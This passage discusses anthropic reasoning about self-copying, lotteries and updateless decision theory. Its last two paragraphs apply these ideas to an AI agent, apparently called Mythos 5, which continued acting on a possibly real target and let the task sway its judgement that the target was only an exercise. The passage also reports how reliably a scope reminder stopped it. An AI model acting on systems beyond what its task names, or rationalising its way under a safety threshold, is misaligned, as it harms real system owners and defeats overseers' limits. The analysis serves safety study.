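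Goals about the world work better in the lottery case. A program that wants its bank account to contain the prize has no reason to copy itself, because copying doesn't change the 1 in 1,000 chance of that happening. A program has a reason to copy itself only if it wants to *see* itself win. Many people do seem to want things for themselves in this sense, and a goal about the world can represent such a wish only if it specifies whose experiences count.

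### Policies chosen in advance

An agent that chooses its policy before the lottery draw doesn't need to assign a probability to waking up as a winner. If the prize is worth $M$ and running the copies costs $k$, the plan without copies is worth $M/1000$ and the plan with them is worth $(M-k)/1000$, so the agent doesn't pay for copies. The answer changes if the agent values each copy's ten seconds of delight, but that is an ordinary reason to make copies and doesn't require a lottery ticket. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's puzzle compares this to copying oneself because it is wonderful to be alive.

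Whether a program should bet as if the 99.9% were right depends on how the bets are counted. Suppose every program that wakes up can buy a slip that pays £1 if the ticket has won. If all million purchases count, the best policy is to buy at any price below about 99.9 pence. If the merged program keeps only one slip, it should pay no more than a tenth of a penny. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* applies similar reasoning about bets to someone who, once deleted, would value the average welfare of the remaining copies. That person would not give up a chocolate bar now so that one of the winning copies could have two, because the expected return is only two bars divided by a million trillion.

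Even an agent that chooses policies can have an incentive to manipulate its location, depending on its preferences. Another participant asks whether someone who faces torture in an hour should make as many untortured copies as possible. By Elga's indifference principle, 99 copies would cut the chance of being the victim to 1%. An updateless agent that cares about total suffering gains nothing from the copies, since one person suffers either way. But if it cares about average suffering, the copies reduce its loss by 99%, so it makes them for much the same reason as the person who hoped to wake up as somebody else. The participant thought that people could not adopt updateless decision theory until they had translated their preferences about what they expect to experience into its terms, and twelve years later reported no significant progress.

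For an agent that might misread its evidence, the natural policy is to decide how to act on mixed signs before it has any work to protect. It could weigh the harm to a real target, $H$, against the value of finishing the exercise, $b$, and stop once the probability that the target is real reaches $b/(b+H)$. If $H$ is 50 times $b$, that limit is about 2%, so Mythos 5 should have stopped when it gave its first answer of 5%.

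Such a policy helps only if the agent cannot revise the probability to get under the limit. Dai's ideal agent avoids this by applying its policy directly to its raw input. A model that must first judge whether its input shows a real system can still let the task influence that judgement, and it may also follow its policy less reliably as it works. When Anthropic's researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if it had taken three more turns since.
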